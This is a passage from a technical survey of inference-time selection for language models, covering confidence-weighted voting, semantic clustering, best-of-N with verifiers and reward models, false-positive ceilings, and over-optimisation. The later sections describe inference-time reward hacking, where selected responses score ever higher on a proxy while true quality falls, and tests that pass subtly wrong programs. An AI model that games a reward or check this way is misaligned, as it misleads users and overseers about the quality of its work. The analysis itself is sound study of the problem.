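DeepConf then summarises these values over a stretch of the response. One version averages them over the last 2,048 tokens. Another averages the least confident tenth of the overlapping windows, because a long confident passage can hide one bad step. DeepConf then keeps only the most confident 10% or 90% of candidates and takes a weighted vote among them. The table gives some results with 512 candidates per problem. The last column uses confidence over the final 2,048 tokens and keeps the top 10%.

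| Model and benchmark | Single answer | Plain vote | Weighted by average confidence | Weighted and filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 62.8% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 78.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

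Weighting votes by average confidence, without discarding any answers, never moved accuracy by more than 0.4 points in these tests. Both the gains and the losses came from the filter. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to confident wrong answers and suggest keeping 90% of answers as the safer setting, though it also gains much less. HMMT and AIME have 30 problems each, so a change of three or four points is about one problem, and the 14-point gain for DeepSeek-8B is more than four problems.

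DeepConf can also save computation. It generates 16 complete candidates to set a confidence threshold, then abandons any later candidate whose confidence drops below that threshold. It stops sampling once one answer holds 95% of the weighted vote. On AIME 2025, this cut GPT-OSS-120B's tokens by 85%, and accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for the plain vote.

Later tests of confidence weighting and filtering have mostly found smaller effects:

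- *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 candidates per question and found that DeepConf-style weights barely changed the vote. Keeping 10% worked less well than in the original study, perhaps because it left only about 13 voters.
- *Adapter Thickets* (2026) filtered by average token probability and gained about half a point for three groups of voters. A model after full reinforcement training gained nothing, probably because its answers already agreed too closely.
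- *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) scored 43.8% with DeepConf on a web-browsing benchmark and 43.2% with a plain vote. The paper adds that some commercial models do not expose the token probabilities that DeepConf needs.
- *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) is more favourable. It tracks how confidence changes over the course of a response, and reports an average gain of 5.4 points over the plain vote and 1.7 over DeepConf's filtered version.

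Another way to get weights is to ask the model how confident it is in each answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) ran a small test in which gpt-4.1-nano rated its confidence from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks, and the weighted vote beat the plain one. This does not work for every model. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B estimate the probability that each of its answers was true. The quarter of answers with the highest estimates were correct 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all answers, so weighting by those estimates would have pushed the vote toward wrong answers.

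### Trusting the most confident candidate instead

If the correct answer is rarely the most common one, a system may do better to return its most confident answer than to take a vote. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 544 questions that require long web searches, using 16 responses per question from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each with a confidence rating generated by the model. Coverage rose from 9.3% with one response to 38.3% with 16. Choosing the answer with the highest confidence rating scored 24.6%, ahead of both the plain vote and the confidence-weighted vote. That score is about halfway between the single-response score and the 16-response coverage, which leaves a selection gap of almost 14 points.

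The model's stated confidence was useful here, even though it differed from actual accuracy by 48 points on average in the main evaluation. Selection only requires correct answers to get higher confidence than wrong ones, and a very overconfident model can still rank its answers fairly well.

However, the benchmark's design favours this result. Zhao and colleagues removed questions that an agent built on an earlier DeepSeek model answered correctly in several attempts, and voting would have worked best on those questions.

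Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, found that whether majority voting or a low-entropy rule works better depends on the benchmark. Their rule chose the response with the lowest entropy near its end, where the model's probabilities strongly favoured a few tokens. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, a single answer scored 45.3%, the low-entropy rule scored 49.9% and voting scored 60.8%. On the harder HMMT 2026, voting scored 29.5%, barely above the 28.5% for a single answer, while the low-entropy rule scored 34.8%. The low-entropy rule also beat voting on GPQA-Diamond and on code. Voting therefore appears to work better when the model's most common answer is usually right, and the low-entropy rule when it usually isn't.

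Choosing the single top-scoring response can give worse results as N grows. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) found this with a different score, based on the spread of the model's internal representations. A larger pool contains more outliers, and one odd response with an extreme score is enough to win. In a weighted vote, that response would still need support from other candidates.

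Confidence can also be a poor measure of quality. Giannone and colleagues found that on medical questions graded with doctors' rubrics, the low-entropy choice scored 1.5% below an average single response. A fluent, confident response can still omit half of what the rubric requires.

### Grouping free text by meaning

The way a program decides whether two answers match depends on the task. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) compares the chosen options for multiple-choice questions and checks whether answers to math problems are mathematically equal. For short factual answers inside sentences, *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) finds phrases shared by several responses and counts the responses containing each one. None of these methods works for essays or advice.

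Semantic clustering extends majority voting to open-ended text. A second, smaller model converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm starts with every response in its own group and repeatedly merges the two nearest groups. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* stops merging at the largest jump in distance between one merge and the next, while *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) picks the number of groups that separates the responses most cleanly. The first paper then returns the response closest on average to the others in the largest group, rather than an average of the embeddings, which would not correspond to any text.

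On 200 competition mathematics problems, where responses were grouped by their extracted answers, that method raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 59% to 67.5% with 32 candidates. On open-ended prompts, the largest gain among three small models was 0.30 points on a ten-point quality scale. The candidates for these prompts hardly differed. On a typical prompt, 97% of the instruction-tuned model's responses fell into one group, compared with 38% for the same model before instruction tuning. All 64 responses to "Should I buy a horse?" opened with the same framing and varied only in the factors they listed. The percentages may overstate how similar the responses were, because embeddings can group two responses that share a template but disagree in substance.

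Raising the temperature did not help. At 1.5, the responses varied more, but their average quality fell by 0.81 points and voting recovered only 0.17 points.

When responses do differ, the largest group is not always the best choice. If a question has several defensible answers, majority voting returns the most common view and drops the others, and the user cannot tell that the model also produced them.

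## Choosing by test or score: best-of-N selection

Unlike voting, best-of-N selection does not need candidates to agree. The system scores each of the N candidates and returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y_i\in\{y_1,\ldots,y_N\}} s(x,y_i)$$

Here s(x, y) is the verifier's score for response y to prompt x. With a pass/fail check, the score is 1 or 0, so best-of-N returns a random candidate from those that pass, or from the whole pool if none pass.

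Best-of-N can select a correct answer that appears only once, if its candidate scores highest. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) gives this as an advantage of a strong verifier over a vote. But a single wrong candidate can also win if it is overrated. Suppose an outcome reward model (ORM) scores c1 to c8 in the eight-candidate example as 0.62, 0.55, 0.40, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.25. Best-of-N returns c4, with the correct answer of 18, whereas the plain vote returned 20. If c6 had scored 0.80, best-of-N would have returned its answer of 24, which no other candidate gave.

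If the original scores serve as vote weights instead, the totals are 1.57 for 20 and 1.52 for 18, so the weighted vote wrongly picks 20, just as the plain vote did. However, *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) compared the rules on AIME 2024, using small models trained both to solve problems and to score solutions, and found that the weighted vote beat both the plain vote and best-of-N with eight or more candidates per problem.

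### Tests and proof checkers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that even a proof checker can reject a valid proof or run out of time, but that the system can then draw another candidate.

Unit tests compare a program's outputs on chosen inputs with the expected ones, so they miss errors that appear only on other inputs. In one example from Stroebl and colleagues, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the tests contained only whole numbers. Competition benchmarks have the same weakness. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program that passed a benchmark's full test suite but failed on a new input that a model had generated to expose differences between candidate programs.

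Often nobody has written tests for the user's problem, so a model has to write them too. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) measured where this goes wrong, using 500 candidates per task and a selection rule called CodeT. CodeT selects programs based on how well they and the generated tests agree. The middle column below shows the best accuracy any rule could reach using only the pattern of passes and failures.

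| Benchmark | CodeT | Best possible use of the same test results | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 84.2% | 90.7% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 88.5% | 93.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 34.0% | 42.9% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 61.7% | 80.3% |

A better selection rule could recover at most 7 points of the selection gap on BigCodeBench. The other 18.6 points come from tests on which correct and incorrect programs behave identically, so recovering them requires better tests.

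### Outcome reward models

The recipe for training an outcome reward model comes from Cobbe and colleagues and has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a generator on the training problems for two epochs, meaning two passes through the data.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one correct or incorrect by its final answer.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, on these labelled solutions for one epoch.

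Later papers, such as *V-STaR* (2024), call this verifier an outcome-supervised reward model. The generator trains for only two epochs because further training made its solutions less varied, and the verifier needs a varied mixture of right and wrong solutions to learn from. With further training, the generator's single-attempt accuracy kept improving, but its coverage over 100 attempts fell.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained the verifier to predict correctness after every token, instead of only at the end. This was harder to learn but gave better results, and they suggest that it made the verifier less likely to memorise final answers. With a small training set, the verifier memorised answers, and best-of-100 was no better than a single answer from the fine-tuned generator.

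A large generator with a small verifier worked much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier relies on coarse cues rather than checking the solution thoroughly. That would also explain why accuracy rose up to 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution with the cues the verifier favors.

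### Scorers that use the generator's internal states

A separate reward model has to process every candidate from the beginning, although the generator has already done so. When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Some recent scorers take the generator's hidden states as input, so they can be much smaller.

*TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a scorer with 0.6 billion parameters to Qwen3-8B, whose weights stay fixed. A program splits the reasoning into steps at blank lines and takes the hidden state of the last token in each step. From these hidden states, the scorer assigns each step probabilities of being right, wrong or "buffer", a class for unclear cases. A candidate's score is the average probability of "right" over its steps.

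Training requires no labels for individual steps. Every step in a solution with a correct final answer gets the label "right", and every step in the others gets "wrong". Many of these labels are false, since a failed solution usually contains some good steps. The buffer class is meant to absorb the errors. For a solution with T steps, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log\left(p_i^{\text{label}}+p_i^{\text{buffer}}\right)$$

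so the scorer pays no penalty for moving probability from the labelled class to the buffer. In principle it could put every step there and bring the loss to zero. The results suggest that this did not happen.

Yu and colleagues tested the scorer on 260 problems from six mathematics competitions, with 32 candidates per problem. At least one candidate was correct on 168 problems. Majority voting solved 124 and the new scorer solved 137. Seven existing reward models, most of them with about seven billion parameters, solved between 105 and 127, and six of them did worse than majority voting. The new scorer was trained on solutions from the same generator whose solutions it later scored, so its lead may come partly from that match and not only from the hidden states.

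*SCATR* (Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) uses even less information, only the hidden state from the model's second-to-last layer at the response's last token. From this, a network with a few million parameters estimates the probability that the response is correct. Training the network typically takes a few hundred problems with automatically checked responses.

When choosing among 16 programs per task from GPT-OSS-20B, this scorer reached 93.2% on HumanEval, compared with 89.8% for a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters. Scoring took 0.18 milliseconds, compared with 132 for the reward model. The scorer did better in seven of eight such coding comparisons. Shyamal and colleagues also tried picking a single response using confidence scores computed from token probabilities, including those from DeepConf, but these did little better than a random choice.

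These scorers work only if the engineer can read the model's hidden states, which commercial services generally do not expose. Each scorer is also specific to one generator, so a new generator needs a new scorer.

### How selection changes the output distribution

Best-of-N changes the distribution of responses that users receive without changing the generator's weights. If scores are continuous, so that ties never occur, the size of this change depends only on N.

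Let u be the share of the generator's responses that score below a given response. For a single random draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner of N draws has a rank below u only if all N draws do, which has probability $u^N$. The density of the winner's rank is therefore $N u^{N-1}$. A fresh draw scores below a winner of rank u with probability u, so the probability that the winner beats it is

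$$\int_0^1 u\cdot N u^{N-1}\,du=\frac{N}{N+1}$$

A shorter argument gives the same result. Among N + 1 independent draws, the last is the best with probability 1/(N + 1).

The usual measure of how far the distribution has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response that best-of-N returns, divide its probability under best-of-N by its probability in a single draw, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the responses returned. It is zero if selection changes nothing, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A single draw has density 1 at every rank, so the ratio is $Nu^{N-1}$ and

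$$\text{KL}=\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

| N | Winner beats a fresh draw | KL in nats | Typical increase in a returned response's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.9 times |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 6.3 times |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 24 times |
| 256 | 99.6% | 4.55 | 95 times |

The last column is the exponential of the KL divergence. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample, so it cannot produce anything that the generator would practically never write.

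Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact for language models, is only an upper bound, because a language model has a finite set of responses and can produce the same one twice. In their example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one scores higher. As N grows, best-of-N soon returns the higher-scoring answer almost every time, but the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

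The formula is nearly exact when every response is rare. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the bound on the formula's error at N = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. Long solutions hardly ever repeat word for word, so the formula should describe the distribution of whole texts well. Final answers repeat often, so their distribution can shift much less than the formula gives.

Researchers use KL to compare best-of-N with reinforcement learning, which can raise the same score by changing the model's weights. They look at how much each method gains for a given shift away from the original model. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-N did better on this comparison. But all of these formulas measure gains in the score, so a 94% chance of beating a fresh draw is only the chance that the verifier scores the selected answer higher, and the verifier may be wrong.

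### The ceiling set by false positives

Suppose a system draws candidates until a verifier accepts one. Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct. The verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability t, its true-positive rate, and a wrong one with probability f, its false-positive rate. A candidate is then correct and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f, so

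$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

This formula doesn't include the number of tries, because each candidate has the same chances as the one before. An answer accepted on the fiftieth try is therefore just as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first. The average number of tries is 1 divided by the denominator. In the table, the verifier accepts every correct candidate (t = 1).

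| p | f | Accepted answer is correct | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 71% | 3.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 9% | 9.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 84% | 16.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | 50.3 |

A verifier that wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers is useful on moderately hard problems but nearly useless on very hard ones, where wrong candidates greatly outnumber correct ones. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows how the benefit depends on Youden's index, t − f, where t and f are the verifier's rates of accepting correct and wrong answers. If a single draw is correct with probability p, the gain over a single draw is p(1 − p)(t − f) / [pt + (1 − p)f]. When t equals f, there is no gain because the verifier's decisions carry no information about which answers are correct.

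With a fixed limit of N candidates, the verifier may accept none. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability of success when the system then returns nothing:

$$S_N=\frac{pt}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right),\qquad s=pt+(1-p)f$$

Consider a case where each candidate has a 5% chance of being correct (p = 0.05), and the test passes every correct candidate (t = 1) and 10% of incorrect ones (f = 0.1). Going from 10 candidates to 30 raises coverage from 40% to 79%, but raises success only from 27% to 34%. In most of the newly covered cases, selection picks an incorrect candidate that passed the test.

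At N = 1 the formula reduces to pt, which can't exceed p, so filtering a single attempt can't produce more correct answers, although it can prevent wrong ones from going out. In Iyengar's data on software repair, one attempt fixed 32.5% of issues without a filter but only 25.1% when a model had to approve the patch, because the model rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt. The best policy for these agents was to use no filter with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

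Stroebl and colleagues measured how far resampling can raise accuracy on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide whether a program was correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. For many of those models, accuracy among accepted programs was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so no amount of resampling would have let them match it.

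They also gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty of c. Submitting an accepted program is worthwhile only if its probability of being correct is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c = 4. With that penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computation was free. More attempts hurt because easy tasks finish early, so the tasks left after several rejections are mostly hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

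These human-written tests accepted every correct program. Stroebl and colleagues expect model-written tests to reject some correct programs and perhaps to widen the gap between weak and strong models.

Iyengar reports that the false-positive rate on HumanEval+ rises with the generator's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues' result looks like the opposite because it uses a different denominator. Iyengar counts the share of wrong programs that pass, and a strong model's wrong programs tend to be nearly right. Stroebl and colleagues count the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on how many wrong programs the model writes. If GPT-4o were correct 90% of the time and Vicuna-7B 10% (invented figures), then at Iyengar's rates 97% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be correct, compared with 88% of Vicuna-7B's. An engineer who changes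 the generator therefore has to measure the verifier's error rates again.

For reward models, setting a separate threshold for each generator can remove this effect. Iyengar found that a stronger generator's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often for 16 of 19 reward models. When he set each generator's threshold so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the stronger generator's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of 19, about what chance would give.

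### Best-of-N or resampling until acceptance

With a verifier that outputs a score, an engineer can either draw N candidates and return the highest-scoring one, or keep drawing until one scores above a threshold. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods at the same average number of candidates. Its main tool is the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient.

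Resampling is provably at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of candidates when the verifier's ROC curve is concave, meaning that it gets flatter from left to right. For example, suppose the verifier is perfect and each candidate has a 20% chance of being correct (p = 0.2). Resampling then takes five candidates on average and always ends with a correct answer. Best-of-5 succeeds only when at least one of its five candidates is correct, which happens 67% of the time. Resampling can draw more than five candidates when it needs to because it stops early on other runs, whereas best-of-5 always draws five.

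Best-of-N has practical advantages that this comparison leaves out. It generates the same number of candidates every time, and it can generate them in parallel. Resampling has to wait for the verdict on each candidate before generating the next. On a problem the generator cannot solve, it continues until the verifier accepts a wrong answer or the system reaches a limit, which Dorner and colleagues set at 25 candidates in the benchmark tests.

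The accuracy of best-of-N also follows from the ROC curve. Let T(f) be the true-positive rate at the threshold where the false-positive rate is f. The probability that a random candidate scores below that threshold is $\psi(f)=(1-p)(1-f)+p(1-T(f))$, and for N of at least 2,

$$P(\text{returned answer correct})=1-(1-p)\,N\int_0^1\psi(f)^{N-1}\,df$$

The subtracted term is the probability that one of the N candidates is wrong and outscores the N − 1 others. If the curve is concave, accuracy never falls as N grows.

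With unlimited candidates, both methods reach the same accuracy. If the verifier's ROC curve has slope m at the origin, that accuracy is pm/(pm + 1 − p), which is 71% for p = 0.2 and m = 10. This is the same false-positive ceiling as before, with m as the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate at the strictest thresholds. Accuracy reaches 100% only if the verifier can accept some correct answers without accepting any wrong ones.

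Results at small N can't be used to predict the limit, because they depend on a different part of the curve, the lenient end. In tests on grade-school arithmetic with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy with few candidates, but their accuracy differed more as the number grew. The proofs apply to one question at a time, but resampling was also ahead across the full test sets, though its lead disappeared at larger budgets.

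A verifier's highest-scoring answers can be reliable in one subject and unreliable in another. Iyengar analysed Weaver, a score that combines several weaker verifiers. Choosing the candidate with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, well above selection by individual judges. On the science questions in GPQA, it gave about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single call to a judge. Testing verifiers on a small set of labelled problems from the intended subject is therefore a better way to choose one than relying on their results elsewhere.

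### Best-of-32 with a corrupted verifier

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured how much a verifier's errors harm best-of-N selection by deliberately corrupting a verifier. A one-billion-parameter model generated 32 solutions to each of 512 grade-school arithmetic problems. Hou took a grader with access to the correct answers, reversed its verdicts at random at a chosen rate, and ran best-of-32 on the same saved solutions at each rate.

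| Selection rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect verifier (equal to coverage) | 0.772 |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 0.531 |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 0.455 |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 0.287 |
| Check of the answer's format only | 0.213 |
| 50% of verdicts reversed | 0.211 |
| One random solution | 0.209 |

Reversing one in ten of the verifier's verdicts removes 43% of the possible gain over picking a solution at random. The loss is so large because many problems have few correct solutions among the 32 in the pool. If only one is correct, a perfect verifier always identifies it. With 10% of verdicts reversed, about three wrong solutions pass, and the system returns the correct one only about 27% of the time.

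Once this verifier's error rate passes some point between 10% and 30%, a vote over the same solutions would do better. The format check had a different problem. It measured whether each response gave its answer in the required form, which had almost no connection with correctness.

The same 10% error rate did no measurable harm when Hou used the verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, so random errors largely cancel, while best-of-N returns a single candidate based on that candidate's verdict. Systematic errors do not cancel. Training with the format check as the reward produced only 16% to 30% of the gain from an exact reward.

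If no good verifier exists for a problem, a system can create easier problems it can check. In *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B invents programming exercises related to the target problem, each with a reference program that supplies the expected outputs, and trains on them before attempting the target. On hard competition problems with no verifier, this raised the average share of correct programs by 35 percentage points. It did not help where the original model had almost no coverage, and it requires a separate training run for each problem.

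## When more candidates make the chosen answer worse

A pass/fail test that accepts some wrong answers limits how accurate best-of-N can get. But with a graded score, accuracy can rise at first and then fall as N grows, if the score's worst errors are at the very top of the ranking. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy fall beyond 400 candidates on school arithmetic. Researchers call it over-optimisation or reward hacking when the returned answer's score keeps rising while its true quality falls.

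Suppose that 20% of a generator's responses to a problem are correct, 1% are wrong but score higher than all the others, and the remaining 79% are wrong and score below the correct ones. A pool of N candidates contains at least one of the overrated 1% with probability 1 − 0.99^N, and best-of-N then returns a wrong answer. The returned answer is correct only if the pool has a correct candidate and no overrated one, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.79^N.

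| N | Pool contains an overrated response | Coverage | Accuracy of best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 89% | 81% |
| 14 | 13% | 96% | 83% |
| 100 | 63% | 100% | 37% |
| 300 | 95% | 100% | 5% |

This scorer ranks a random correct response above a random wrong one 98.75% of the time, so a routine test would reveal almost nothing wrong with it. But its few errors are all among the highest-scored responses, so its ROC curve starts flat instead of steep. The curve is therefore not concave, and the guarantee that accuracy never falls as N increases does not apply.

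*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares the effect to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value most, and a large overestimate is more likely when there are more bidders.

### Measuring the decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Judging true quality at every N would have taken a huge number of human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They scored pairs of responses with this "gold" model and labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they ran best-of-N with a proxy and measured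 the gold scores of the chosen responses.

The gold score rose with N and then fell. A simple curve fitted the results:

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

R is the average gain in gold score over a single draw, in standard deviations. KL is the divergence between the best-of-N distribution and the generator's own, which the researchers computed from N with the standard formula. The coefficient α sets the initial benefit of selection and β sets how fast the proxy's errors cancel it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β).

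With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 candidates, then falls to 0.95 at 1,000 and 0.66 at 60,000. The decline is slow because d grows with the square root of the logarithm of N, so an engineer who tests only a few values of N could easily miss it.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula based on data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Both coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached a higher peak. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

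Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score equals the gold score X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z, and both average zero, then

$$E[X\mid \text{proxy score}=s]=s\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

With equal variances, half of any increase in the proxy score is real. Noise makes the gain smaller than it looks, but a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to selected responses that differ from the proxy's training data. If longer answers are better throughout that data, for example, the proxy may still give longer answers higher scores where extra length no longer helps.

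They found no equally clean rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for such a rule using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and N up to 8,192. As they raised the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so the results show only that the gain grows very slowly with data. Their theoretical model limits the gain to a multiple of $\sqrt{\min(\log M, \text{KL})}$. A scorer trained on more comparisons can therefore support a larger N, though the extra benefit is small.

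All these experiments use a model to define true quality, so benchmarks with answer keys give a more direct check. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 responses per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used a small, older reward model called OASST to choose one. On grade-school arithmetic, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

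### Whether a well-chosen N is good enough

Two theoretical papers define quality differently, and so reach different conclusions about whether best-of-N can match the best possible selection rule when N is chosen to avoid these declines.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that every response has a true numerical reward, but that the selection rule can use only a score. Let ε² be the average squared difference between score and reward over the generator's responses. Let π(y) be the generator's probability of response y, and let π* be a better target distribution, such as the generator restricted to correct answers. Regret is the average true reward under π* minus the average true reward of the returned response.

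How hard π* is to match depends on the average of π*(y)/π(y) over responses drawn from π*. Huang and colleagues call this average coverage, but it differs from pass@N, so "coverage coefficient", or C, is a safer name. A low C means the generator already gives good responses plenty of probability. If 5% of the generator's responses are correct and π* is the generator restricted to those, C = 1/0.05 = 20.

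For rewards between 0 and 1, and for N sufficiently large compared with C, the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term is the loss from not finding a good response, and it shrinks with more candidates. The second is the loss from trusting the score, and it grows because a larger N can further raise the probability of a response whose score is badly wrong. Let w(y) be the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of y. The average error among selected responses is the average of w × error under the generator, which is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{E_\pi[w^2]}$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The average of w² under the generator equals the average of w among selected responses, which is at most N because w never exceeds N.

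The best N balances the two terms and leaves a regret of order $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The lowest regret that any rule can guarantee is of order $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/2}$. With C close to 1 and ε = 0.001, and ignoring constants, these come to 0.01 and 0.001. Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which best-of-N does as badly as the bounds allow. Its regret on these problems grows with $\sqrt{N}$, and no choice of N brings it down to the lowest order. These results describe worst cases, and accuracy need not fall as N grows if the scorer's top-ranked responses are the best ones.

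Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead measure win rate, the probability that the returned response is truly better than a fresh draw from the generator, counting a tie as half a win. They measure the scorer's error, δ, by how often the score misranks two random responses. They argue that this fits practice, because developers usually train reward models on comparisons and have no true numerical reward to check against. Doubling every score also changes the squared error but not best-of-N's choices.

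To describe how hard π* is to match, they take the amount by which π* exceeds M times the generator's probability:

$$\mathcal{E}_M=\sum_y \max\bigl(\pi^*(y)-M\pi(y),\,0\bigr)$$

In the example where 5% of responses are correct, $\mathcal{E}_M$ is zero once M reaches 20. No rule can guarantee a win-rate regret of lower order than the minimum of $M\delta+\mathcal{E}_M$ over M. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor, so by this standard it is essentially optimal.

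| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the returned response | Average true reward | Win rate against a fresh draw |
| Error of the scorer | Mean squared difference from the true reward | Disagreement about pairs |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Can fall well short of the optimum | Optimal apart from a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-N with N too large | Can get worse | Can get worse |

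Both results can be true because the problems on which best-of-N fails in the first theory depend on rare responses with large differences in reward. Such responses hardly affect a win rate, which measures how often one response is better than another but not by how much. Neither measure of error bounds the other. For example, a scorer can rank every pair correctly and still have a very large squared error.

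When every response is either right or wrong, a well-chosen N is close to optimal under each theory, so the dispute matters little for mathematics problems or code with tests. It does matter for open-ended answers. There, win rate seems to describe more realistically how developers evaluate models, but it is a poor guide when some failures are far worse than others, because slightly clumsy medical advice and dangerous medical advice can both count as one loss.

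### Choosing a smaller N

Drawing fewer candidates is the only remedy that also saves computation. However, it reduces coverage, and finding the right N requires some responses whose true quality is known. Huang and colleagues warn that the best N may be impossible to know in advance, especially for an individual prompt.

Khalaf and colleagues offer a procedure, HedgeTune, for finding it:

1. Collect responses and obtain both the ordinary score and a trusted measure of quality for each, for example from people or from a stronger but more expensive model.
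2. Replace each ordinary score by its rank u, between 0 and 1.
3. Let r(u) be the true quality of responses at rank u, and find the N at which the expected quality of the selected response stops rising:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0$$

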